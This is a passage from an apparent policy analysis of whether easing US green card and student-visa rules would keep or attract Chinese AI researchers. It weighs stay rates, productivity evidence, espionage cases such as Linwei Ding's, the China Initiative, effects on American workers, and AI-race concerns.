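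There is even less room for gains if more graduates already stay. At the 90 percent rate in the 2017 survey, only about 620 people leave from each class, so a gain of 460 to 520 would require at least three-quarters of them to change their minds. In federal counts, the share of Chinese graduates who stay has remained within a fairly narrow range while the green card queue has varied. Burke cited rates of 90 percent for the 2006–08 graduates after ten years and 83 percent for the 2011–13 graduates after five, and rates since then have been between 81 and 88 percent. Green card policy alone probably couldn't restore the near-total retention of the 1990s, when China offered scientists far less.

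Only about half of foreign master's graduates stay long term, so their stay rate has more room to rise than the rate for PhDs, and in AI they far outnumber PhDs. The 2022 House bill would have covered some of them, and Durbin's amendment many more. Covering them could move more people than any other part of these proposals, but it has the least evidence behind it, because nobody appears to have estimated how master's graduates respond to the green card queue. Most of those people would be engineers, since few top researchers stop at a master's degree.

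### Would a green card bring in new people?

Recruitment has more room to grow than retention. By the earlier rough estimate, about 10,000 NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China worked in China in 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the United States. If American employers attracted 1 percent of those in China, they would gain 100 people, the same number they would gain from two years of better retention among Chinese computer science PhDs.

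There is little evidence that the promise of a green card would attract Chinese AI researchers. Sweden's 2014 reform kept more graduates in the country, but there was no sign that it attracted more doctoral students.

American doctorate figures weakly suggest that the green card queue does not deter many Chinese PhD students. Chinese citizens earned about 3,400 American STEM doctorates a year between 2000 and 2015 and now earn about 6,200 a year in science and engineering, although applicants from China have faced a lasting queue since 2005. Enrolment might have grown faster without the queue. But a 22-year-old choosing a doctoral programme would be ten years or more from a green card, and Congress could change the law several times before then, so she may care more about the laboratory and her first visa.

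Canada has come closer to testing how much people who already have jobs value a better immigration status. In July 2023 it offered open work permits, valid with almost any employer, to 10,000 H-1B holders in the United States, and applicants filled every place within two days. This shows strong demand for the freedom that a green card gives, but not how many applicants moved. H-1B holders had also already left home once, so their response may not predict that of an engineer settled in Hangzhou.

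China's experience suggests that an easy visa is not enough to attract researchers. In 2025 China introduced the K visa, which young foreign scientists and engineers can get without a job offer. ITIF warned that it could draw foreign graduates away from the United States. So far Chinese companies have had trouble attracting foreign AI researchers, according to press reports on the Carnegie survey, but the K visa is too new to judge. It also does not give permanent residence, so its record would be an imperfect guide to the effect of easier green cards.

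American companies can still usually outbid Chinese ones, but a researcher in Beijing who accepts an offer must first get a temporary visa and then join the back of the green card queue. Immediate permanent residence would remove both obstacles for the few hundred people a company might want to recruit individually. No country seems to have published a study of how many researchers come because of such a route.

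### Easing student entry

Student visas come before green cards, and a fairly small change in the number of students matters more than a large change in the green card queue. For every 100 fewer Chinese students who complete American doctorates, about 83 fewer Chinese PhDs live in the United States five years later. A 9 to 10 percent fall in completed doctorates would therefore cancel the 460 to 520 people gained by closing the EB-2 gap.

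A fall of that size is plausible. Forty-two research universities admitted 11 percent fewer new PhD students this year. If they cut Chinese places in proportion and other universities did the same, that drop alone would cancel the gain from green card reform.

Rescinding Proclamation 10043 would be the most direct way to admit more Chinese graduate students, and a president could do it without Congress. CSET estimated that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. If a fifth of them would have earned doctorates, 83 percent of those would have stayed, and universities have given half of the blocked students' places to other Chinese students, the net gain would be about 250 to 415 PhDs a year, somewhat less than the estimate for closing the EB-2 gap. If the other four-fifths would have been master's students and half of them would have stayed, the gain would include another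 600 to 1,000 people a year, again assuming that half of the places went to other Chinese students. These figures depend on an old estimate of how many students the proclamation stops, and officials may now apply it more widely or more narrowly.

Other changes would help students of every nationality. The government could drop the four-year limit on student stays that a judge blocked in September. When the first Trump administration proposed a similar limit, it forecast more than 300,000 extension applications a year, and Burke noted that USCIS was then taking five and a half months to process the form.

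Congress could also let doctoral applicants like Lin say openly that they hope to stay and work in the United States. The 2022 House bill included this change for STEM doctoral students, according to NAFSA's *The America COMPETES Act (H.R. 4521)*. The change would make it easier to enter the country as well as to stay, but the effect on AI would take time, because a student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in about 2032.

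## The case for recruiting Chinese AI talent

Cutting China's green card wait to that of most other countries might keep about 50 more Chinese computer scientists in the United States from each graduating class. People who want the country to recruit more of them argue that even small numbers matter, because AI progress depends heavily on a few people. The full argument has five parts:

1. A small number of researchers has a large effect on AI progress.
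2. Many of those researchers come from China.
3. They produce more in the United States than they would in China, or the United States benefits more from what they produce.
4. Each researcher the United States gains is one that China loses.
5. The gain is larger than the cost.

Organisations that favour recruitment make the case in different ways. CSET calls the ability to attract and keep international talent one of America's greatest advantages over China in AI. Ma and Yang's survey for the Carnegie Endowment describes the race to build the best models as essentially a "proxy competition for talent". Sheehan and Zhuang, also at Carnegie, want better AI preparation in American high schools, more research grants and more dependable visas.

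In their gloomier Hoover Institution update, Johnston and Zegart think the United States can no longer count on a permanent lead in talent and has to earn whatever advantage its universities still give it. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, they believe neither visa curbs nor export controls will close the gap on their own.

ITIF hardly mentions star researchers. It wants its green card category for science and engineering graduates because it sees a shortage of technical workers in the United States. That argument applies equally to German and Chinese engineers, and it doesn't depend on what China loses.

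Simon (2026) wrote the brief *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. He rejects the idea of a race for individual scientists and argues that the American system has done well because it attracts foreign students, employs them in its laboratories, keeps many of them through their best years and turns their work into products and companies. He calls this the "capture effect". Even those who go home, he argues, leave the United States better off because they first spend years producing research there. Like ITIF, he wants an easier path to permanent residence for science graduates.

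### How much a few researchers matter

ResNet, a neural-network design from 2015, shows how far one small team's work can spread. Very deep networks had been hard to train. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing had each block of layers learn only a correction to its input, which the network then added to that input. This let engineers train networks with many more layers. *Nature* ranked the ResNet paper as this century's most cited research, according to Phoenix (凤凰网), and nearly all generative AI models use the idea. DeepSeek also depends on a small core, since only 31 of its 356 authors appear on all seven of its main papers.

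Companies pay as though a few people matter a great deal. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired two executives and 14 AI researchers, mostly from OpenAI. Palazzolo and Huang reported in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At* that the group would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That price reflects the researchers' value to Meta in competing with its rivals, but the United States as a whole gains little or nothing when a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta.

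A shorter queue would also mainly affect more ordinary PhD graduates, not the researchers who attract such offers. Meta found its hires largely at other American companies, so the existing system had already let them in and kept them, despite its delays. If one of the 50 extra computer scientists each year went on to do work of the highest importance, the reform might still be worth a great deal, but nobody has estimated how many would.

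AI systems that do research could change the value of both established researchers and new graduates. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI researcher rated the company's model above most human interns. If companies need fewer junior people to run experiments, a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may find little demand for her skills in 2032. But someone still has to decide which experiments get the computing power, and a person who chooses well can get more done with hundreds of AI agents than with five interns. Leading researchers would then be worth more and average ones less, which would favour recruiting a few established people over keeping whole graduating classes. If AI systems soon choose experiments better than leading researchers do, a country's computing power will matter more than where researchers live.

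### Chinese-born researchers in American AI teams

Researchers from China make up a large part of the best-known American AI teams, though the share varies a lot with the team and how people count. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the company's superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to a memo described in the New York Times article *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

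A longer list of 44 members of Meta's team circulated soon afterwards. NDTV's *List of 44 People in Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed* reported that about half came from China and three-quarters had PhDs. The list is weaker evidence than the memo because a social media user posted it and attributed it to an anonymous employee.

At OpenAI the share looks much lower. Phoenix reported that The Economist found 15 percent of the people credited on GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That count leaves out anyone born in China who took every degree abroad, and it covers a far larger group than Zuckerberg's 11 names. At Elon Musk's xAI, five of the 12 founders were of Chinese descent, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Descent is the broadest of these measures, since it can include people who grew up in North America.

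Conference papers cover far more people than any one company employs. At NeurIPS in 2019, 27 percent of authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 31 percent in the United States. The share with first degrees from China has grown since then.

A large share does not by itself show how much the companies would lose without these researchers, because they could hire their second choices instead. For a job paying $200,000, the second choice is probably almost as good as the first. But Meta made some offers of more than $150 million, according to NDTV, which suggests that it saw a large gap between the very best candidates and the next best.

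### Do researchers produce more in the United States?

The most detailed evidence on immigrants' output comes from patents. In *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2023) linked patent records to a database covering more than 230 million Social Security numbers. Americans normally get these government ID numbers in childhood, so the researchers classified inventors as immigrants if they got theirs as adults.

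*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*, a National Bureau of Economic Research article, gives the shares in the middle column below. The last column is calculated from those shares.

| Measure | Immigrants' share | Average immigrant inventor compared with other inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors | 16.5% | |
| Patents | 23.3% | 54% more |
| Citations to their patents | 22.9% | 50% more |
| Top 10% of patents | 24.7% | 66% more |
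| Market value of patents | 25.2% | 70% more |

Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much inventors help their collaborators. An inventor's early death usually has nothing to do with how well the team was doing, so any later fall in the collaborators' patenting shows roughly how much the inventor had helped them. The fall was larger when the inventor was an immigrant. Bernstein and colleagues credited immigrants with 36 percent of American innovation, counting both their own patents and their help to collaborators.

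These results cover immigrants of every nationality and inventors in every field between 1990 and 2016. AI companies often publish their advances or keep them secret instead of patenting them. ITIF's *Immigrant Inventors Produce 23 Percent of US Patents* (2023) pointed out that immigrants also tend to live in centres of innovation, and some of their advantage over American-born inventors comes from that.

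A more basic problem is that Bernstein and colleagues compared immigrants with Americans, whereas the case for recruitment needs a comparison of the same researcher in the United States and in China. The closest available evidence is the study of China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which found that returnees published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad. That is evidence against recruitment, but most of the returnees gained their own laboratory by moving, so it is weak evidence about a researcher who already has a good job at Google.

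In AI, the strongest reason to expect higher output in the United States is access to money and chips. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article on Stanford University's annual AI report. That 23-to-1 ratio exaggerates the difference if Chinese state funding makes up part of it. Sheehan and Zhuang also think American researchers have much better access to the most advanced chips. A researcher whose ideas need huge training runs to test will therefore usually make more progress in the United States.

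ResNet shows that important work can be done outside the United States, though the Beijing laboratory that produced it belonged to an American company. Even if researchers were equally productive in both countries, Simon's argument would still give the United States a reason to want them. A company that Lin founds in California hires people there, pays American taxes and normally holds its patents under American law.

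### Gaining a researcher and denying one to China

Suppose Lin gets tired of waiting for a green card and has offers from a university in Toronto and a company in Hangzhou. If the only goal is for the United States to benefit from her work, it loses about as much whichever offer she takes. But if the only goal is to keep her from a rival, it loses nothing when she moves to Toronto, because China gains no more from her work in Canada than it would in California.

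A few researchers leave the United States for countries other than China, including three of the hundred in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, and keeping them would add to American talent without reducing China's. For the green card queue, however, gaining talent and denying it to China mostly go together. Kahn and MacGarvie found that nearly everyone the delay drove out went back to China, so keeping one of those graduates also means China has one fewer.

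If the goal is to gain talent, refusing a student visa is counterproductive, because the United States loses a likely future researcher and China usually keeps one. Refusal makes sense only if the goal is to deny the student American training, and that training would be worth more to China than the student would be to the United States.

China trains so many researchers that losing a few probably hurts it little. Phoenix cited a count by the research-data company Digital Science, which found 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Fifty people are about 0.4 percent of the American total and 0.1 percent of the Chinese one. The count probably misses many Americans at companies that publish little, so the true difference may be smaller. China also has many good candidates to replace any researcher who leaves.

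Only ten of the 31 people on all seven DeepSeek papers, about a third, have spent their whole recorded careers in Chinese institutions, compared with more than half of the company's authors overall. People with experience abroad therefore seem to matter more to DeepSeek than their share of its authors would suggest. Errors in the career records may explain part of the gap, because the records of people with many papers are more likely to include someone else's work.

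### What returnees take home

Johnston and Zegart emphasise that most of the 80 DeepSeek authors with an American affiliation are now in China, where they use methods they learned in the United States. Some people conclude that American universities should train fewer Chinese students.

Federal stay rates suggest that training Chinese scientists in America benefits China on balance only if China gains a great deal from each one who returns. Of every 100 Chinese citizens who earn American science doctorates, at most 17 are in China five years later. If American universities had rejected all 100 and they had all stayed in China, China would have 100 researchers with Chinese doctorates instead of 17 with American ones. China comes out ahead only if American training makes each returnee about six times as valuable as a Chinese doctorate would have, or three times as valuable if a third of the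 graduates eventually go home.

Some returnees may well clear that bar. The company founders and professors among the ten returnees in the Carnegie sample can each pass on what they know to dozens of people. But some of the students whom American universities turned away would go to Britain or Singapore, so China would not keep all 100.

The worry that Chinese researchers will return home with their skills is a reason to make it easier for those already trained in the United States to stay. It weighs against recruitment only when the government is deciding whether to admit them.

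### Researchers who publish from China

The United States still gets some benefit from the work of researchers who go home, because much Chinese AI work is open to anyone. Yang Zhilin's company, Moonshot AI, has raised more than $1 billion and lets people download its Kimi models and run them on their own computers. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many American start-ups build on Kimi and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models because they perform well and cost less than closed models from companies such as OpenAI.

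American and Chinese organisations have also written more papers together since 2018 than organisations from any other two countries, according to alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research. Microsoft alone has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers, Metz and Tan reported.

A downloaded model contains little of what its makers learned while building it, such as which experiments failed and how they rescued a training run that was going wrong. That knowledge spreads mainly when people move. In a Channel NewsAsia report, *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that tighter restrictions would do the most damage to this kind of exchange: "What stops moving is the tacit layer". Li expected famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, while students,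 mid-career engineers and first-time founders moved less.

Open models also help China. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that they let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, and that this adoption produces data from real use. If American start-ups and Chinese factories both use Yang's models, he has still contributed more to China than he would have at an American company.

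Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects China's most powerful AI models to stop being freely downloadable. If he is right, the United States will benefit less from the work of Chinese researchers in China, and where they live will matter more.

### Is the gain worth the cost?

Sheehan told Metz and Tan that the benefits of hiring and working with Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Helen Toner, then interim head of CSET, said people saw the Trump administration's crackdown as "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI". Both know the field well, but neither quantified the benefit or the risk.

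Simon comes closer to an estimate by asking what it would take to replace these people. He puts the Chinese share of graduate enrolment in engineering and computer science at about 30 percent, and Chinese students' yearly spending on tuition and living costs at $12 billion to $15 billion. A country that shut them out would have to spend heavily to train or hire others for its laboratories, and he sees little sign that the United States is doing so. His figures mainly support admitting students, and a green card reform would affect only a small part of what those students spend.

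Granting a green card to a researcher like Lin, who already works in an American laboratory, adds less risk than hiring her did. By the time she reaches the front of the queue, her AI company has already given her access to its work. But unless Congress adds visas, her green card uses one that would otherwise go to someone else in line, who may be an Indian engineer at the same company.

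## Security risks and other objections

Opponents of recruiting Chinese AI researchers mainly cite security risks. Researchers can take secrets out of American laboratories, and the Chinese government can pressure its citizens in ways an American employer may never see. Other critics worry about the effects on American workers, fairness to other nationalities, China's loss of talent, and a faster AI race.

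### How secrets could reach China through researchers

The most valuable secrets in AI are files small enough to carry. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the resulting numbers, called weights, fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Chip designs and the software that makes thousands of chips work together are also files.

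American policy may have made these files more tempting. William Hannas, who has written about scientists returning to China, told GZERO Media in 2024 that export controls push China to find other ways to get what it needs. He said leading Chinese scientists admit they lag in algorithms as well as chips, and ideas are much harder for governments to control than hardware.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law adds to the worry because it requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. It makes no exception for citizens living abroad. Lawyers disagree about how far Beijing could enforce it in California, but police in Wuhan can still put pressure on Lin by visiting Lin's parents.

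Chinese officials have used relatives in this way. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Matthew Olsen (2022), then the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, described a case from Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to force certain people to return to China. He said the people running the campaign threatened one target's daughter over social media and brought his elderly father to the United States to warn him that the family would be harmed if he did not go back. The department charged nine people. None of Olsen's examples involved threats to a scientist's family to obtain research, though a scientist who gave in to such a threat would have good reason to hide it.

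In the best-documented attempt to recruit an engineer, a Chinese intelligence officer named Yanjun Xu arranged in 2017 for a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, and later asked him for data on jet engines. The FBI had found out about the trip, and the engineer helped its agents lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

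### The Google engineer

The leading AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022, around the time a Chinese startup was recruiting him as chief technology officer, he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. Over the next year he took more than 2,000 pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. By early 2023 he was also setting up a company in China and telling potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

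In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years a count, compared with ten for stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts against Ding in August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023 and promised to help China catch up in computing power, but he had copied most of the files months earlier. Chhabria found that the evidence suggested only that by the end of 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google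 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. Defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing and a defendant's ineptitude can both undermine an economic espionage charge.

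On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese start-ups. *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (China Money Network, 2026) still described Ding as convicted of espionage two months after the judge's ruling.

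Ding's case is good evidence that one employee can copy a great deal before anyone notices, but it offers little evidence of coercion, because he seems to have acted for money without being pressured.

### How common theft is

Nobody knows how many AI researchers steal secrets for China. The FBI called Ding's January conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage, and the August ruling apparently left no such conviction standing. Officials suspect far more theft than they can prove. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in early 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology, of every kind and in every industry.

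The added risk of theft depends heavily on how many thefts go undetected, as a rough calculation shows. If 10,000 Chinese-origin researchers and engineers work in American AI, and the authorities detect one theft among them every five years, that is one detected theft per 50,000 years of work. If closing the EB-2 gap kept 50 more computer scientists from each graduating class, and each worked for 20 years, the class would add 1,000 years of work and about a 2 percent chance of one more detected theft. The reform would lead to an average of one theft per class only if the authorities were missing 49 of every 50 thefts.

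It is possible to miss that many. Ding copied files for about a year, and he still had them when he prepared to resign in December 2023. A single theft of a leading model's weights could also do more damage than 50 good researchers could offset. But losing those 50 would carry a security risk too, since most would probably go back to China with what they remembered, and employers cannot search someone's memory.

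### What a green card changes

Lin's employer decides which files she can see at work, usually long before she gets a green card, so the card itself does not give her access. It also does not qualify her for classified government work, because security clearances normally require citizenship.

A green card does remove one government check. Under the Commerce Department's export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, a "deemed export". A company that wanted Lin to work on certain chip designs while she was on an H-1B could need a licence, which the government could refuse. Permanent residents are exempt, so the company could show her the same designs once she had a green card. Research intended for publication is generally outside these rules. How much the exemption matters in AI depends on which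 technologies the government controls, and the government has changed its chip controls several times since 2022.

A green card also makes it harder to deport a suspect or avoid hiring one. The government can revoke a visa quickly, but it generally has to take a permanent resident before an immigration judge. A theft conviction can make a permanent resident deportable if the sentence is a year or more, and Ding's sentence was one day short. Federal law generally bars employers from preferring citizens to recent permanent residents when hiring, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. H-1B workers don't have this protection.

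However, the green card application gives the government another chance to screen applicants, who must give fingerprints and go through new background checks. The law also bars most Communist Party members from immigrating, unless they joined involuntarily or left the party long enough ago. It has no equivalent bar for temporary workers.

A secure immigration status may also make people harder to coerce. An H-1B worker may fear losing her visa if she tells the FBI that a stranger from home has been asking about her laboratory. A permanent resident has less to fear, though nobody seems to have measured whether green card holders report more approaches. Once Lin became a US citizen, she could bring her parents over, out of the reach of the Wuhan police. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so the wording of Article 7 would no longer cover her. A longer wait for a green card therefore extends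 the time her family is most exposed.

### Screening, access controls or exclusion

Screening examines an applicant's past. The government can check where applicants studied, who paid for their studies and whether they have a record of contact with China's military. Proclamation 10043 does this crudely, judging students by their institutions. Ding's case shows the limit of screening. He began copying files three years after Google hired him in 2019, so a check that year could not have found a plan he apparently did not yet have.

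Controls inside the laboratory apply to everyone who works there. A company can limit who opens its most important files, record every copy and block large transfers to outside accounts. Google had such safeguards, but Ding got past them. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. He also had a colleague scan his badge at an American office while he was in China. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and recommends keeping every copy on a few closely watched systems and reducing the number of people with access.

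Excluding people by nationality is the only one of these policies that does not depend on detecting a threat. It would have kept Ding out of Google, but it would also have excluded the Chinese citizens among the roughly 42 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions who earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

| Threat | Screening before a visa or green card | Access controls | Excluding Chinese citizens |
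|---|---|---|---|
| Employee decides years later to copy files | Misses it | Limit and record what he takes | Prevents it, unless he has become American |
| Officials press an employee through relatives | Usually misses it | Limit and record what she takes | Prevents it, unless she has become American |
| Hackers break in from abroad | No effect | Can stop or slow them | No effect |
| Employee with no tie to China steals | Might catch a past offence | Limit and record what he takes | No effect |

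The exception for naturalised Americans matters in practice. Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed military sensors, including ones that detect missile launches. He received 46 months in prison, the Justice Department announced, almost four times Ding's sentence. Insiders may also work for other countries or for themselves. In October 2026 a court kept in custody a former OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors stressed his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. He has not been convicted.

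Stricter green card rules would not stop rivals from learning from a model through distillation, which requires no one inside the company. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which it can often collect through an ordinary account. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

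### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a campaign aimed at one country, the China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced in November 2018. He wanted prosecutors to prioritize trade-secret theft that benefited China and to find what the Justice Department called non-traditional collectors, such as researchers in universities and laboratories.

Prosecutors soon charged people with offenses other than spying. Many of the academic cases were about whether a professor had told a funding agency about a Chinese post or grant. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and 148 defendants by late 2021. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted, though many cases were still open. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that prosecutors later used against Ding.

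Several of the best-known academic prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent 371 days under charges, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* reports that the government dropped his case in January 2022 and conceded that it could no longer meet its burden of proof.

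Some cases succeeded, including Xu's. A jury took less than three hours to convict Charles Lieber, a leading Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, on all charges related to Chinese research funding (Chemistry World's *All China articles*). He served two days in prison and six months of home confinement, and in 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen, China.

Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022 after a three-month review. He still considered China a greater threat than any other country and said genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. But he thought grouping cases under China's name had contributed to a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. Scientists had also told him the grant cases were creating a chilling atmosphere. He assigned his own division to supervise these cases, told it to weigh evidence of intent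 and the link to national security, and said a researcher who voluntarily corrected an omission would be less likely to face charges.

Olsen also gave a security reason for the change, arguing that if Chinese scientists distrust the department, it loses the help of the people Beijing targets. The GE engineer's cooperation put Xu in prison.

### Renewed scrutiny since 2025

House Republicans tried to revive the initiative through a directive in the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025). The committee approved the package by 34 votes to 28 that September. Tom Cole, its chairman, defended the directive as necessary to counter Chinese theft of technology. Representative Chu and Senator Hirono, both Democrats, organised a letter against it, and more than 1,000 academics also opposed it, according to the Asian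 American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026). Congress removed the language before the final vote in January 2026. The committee's summary for the following year, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, does not mention the initiative, but it proposes almost doubling the budget of the bureau that enforces export controls, to $450 million.

Defence lawyers say the scrutiny associated with the China Initiative has returned without the name. In *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026), Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of people with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. He mentioned search warrants at clients' homes and stops at the border. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, said in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers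 say* (Samson, 2026) that the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which attracts less attention than prosecution. Lawyers who defend researchers see only those in trouble, and no public figures show how many investigations are open.

Most of the recent public prosecutions come from outside AI. Youhuang Xiang, a biology researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention over smuggled bacterial samples. The authorities also accused him of hiding his Communist Party membership. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and the government deported him. Vetting of workers has also become stricter. Since December 2025 the State Department has told H-1B applicants to make their social media accounts public, as students already had to. These measures affect people on temporary visas, so they give researchers another reason to want a green card quickly. They would also frighten some of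 the permanent residents Xie and colleagues surveyed.

### American workers and students

The Trump administration justified its $100,000 charge on H-1B petitions partly by saying that companies used the visa to replace Americans. The economist George Borjas has made the most careful academic case for this worry. In *Immigration in High-Skill Labor Markets* (2006), he estimated that when immigration raises the supply of doctorates in a field by 10 percent, the earnings of competing workers fall by 3 to 4 percent.

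By that estimate, a green card reform would lower earnings only slightly. Keeping 50 more computer scientists from each class would add about 2 percent to the supply. If that continued for a full career, earnings in the field would be about 0.6 to 0.8 percent lower. Borjas also attributed about half of the fall in earnings to the spread of low-paid postdoctoral posts. Lan found that green cards moved Chinese PhDs out of those posts, which would make the harm even smaller.

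Borjas and Kirk Doran found stronger competition in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Several hundred Soviet mathematicians settled in the United States after 1992. Americans in the same specialties then published less and more often moved to lower-ranked universities. The number of mathematics professorships was nearly fixed, so hiring a newcomer usually meant not hiring someone else.

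AI companies can create jobs far more easily than mathematics departments could in the 1990s. But a company with a limited supply of chips can run only so many researchers' experiments, so computing power may limit jobs as the fixed number of professorships did in mathematics. An American who loses a place on a top team to a Chinese colleague is worse off even if the industry grows. But the colleague is usually already in the country and competing for that place, and a green card makes her less likely to accept low pay to keep a visa. Giving her a green card also takes no doctoral places from American students, whereas admitting more Chinese students would if universities did not add places.

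### One nationality in a shared queue

Congress would struggle to justify giving a green card to a Chinese researcher who applied in 2026 before an Indian engineer who has been waiting in EB-2 since late 2013. Supporters of the per-country cap, such as the Center for Immigration Studies, have a different objection. They fear that applicants born in India and China would get most of the visas if the cap were lifted.

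Congress did favour one nationality with the Chinese Student Protection Act, and deducted the visas from China's allowance in later years. A similar arrangement would hurt other Chinese applicants more today. If Congress admitted 500 Chinese AI researchers a year, plus their families, and deducted their visas from China's guaranteed share of EB-1 and EB-2, other Chinese applicants would lose almost a fifth of that share in a year with the minimum number of visas.

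An exemption for all science PhDs avoids both complaints because it takes no visas from other applicants and applies regardless of country of birth. Critics who want less immigration overall would still object, since every exempted researcher adds to the total.

### The loss to China

China paid for much of these researchers' schooling, and some philosophers think that gives it a claim on them. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock argues that a poor country may require its skilled graduates to work there for a time, or to pay tax after they leave, if their departure harms the people left behind. Michael Blake replies in the same book that a state has no right to keep people who want to leave.

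Brock is writing about countries that are short of doctors and teachers. China has plenty of AI researchers, so losing some of them does not leave its people without a basic service. A Chinese family may suffer a serious loss when an only child settles in California, but if she stays despite a long wait for a green card, the wait only prolongs the separation.

### Speeding up an AI race

Some people who fear advanced AI would rather slow its development everywhere. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people give up on this too easily and treat a race as inevitable. On this view, moving a researcher from Hangzhou to a better-equipped American laboratory does harm, because the researcher will probably make faster progress there.

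*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a reason to doubt this. It presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each can go faster by neglecting safety, and the more the winner neglects it, the more likely a disaster becomes. If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. Recruiting talent from the runner-up would then make the outcome safer.

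The model assumes that a leader would use its advantage to be more cautious, but a real company or government might use it to go even faster. American companies also compete with one another, so a wide lead over China would not end the race among them. China could respond to an American recruiting drive by spending more on its own laboratories or making it harder for its researchers to leave.

A shorter green card queue would not change the pace of the AI race much, because it involves only 50 computer scientists a year. Chips and research budgets are a better focus for anyone worried about the race. Recruiting a few hundred established researchers would matter more, so concern about the race is a stronger objection to that proposal than to a shorter queue.
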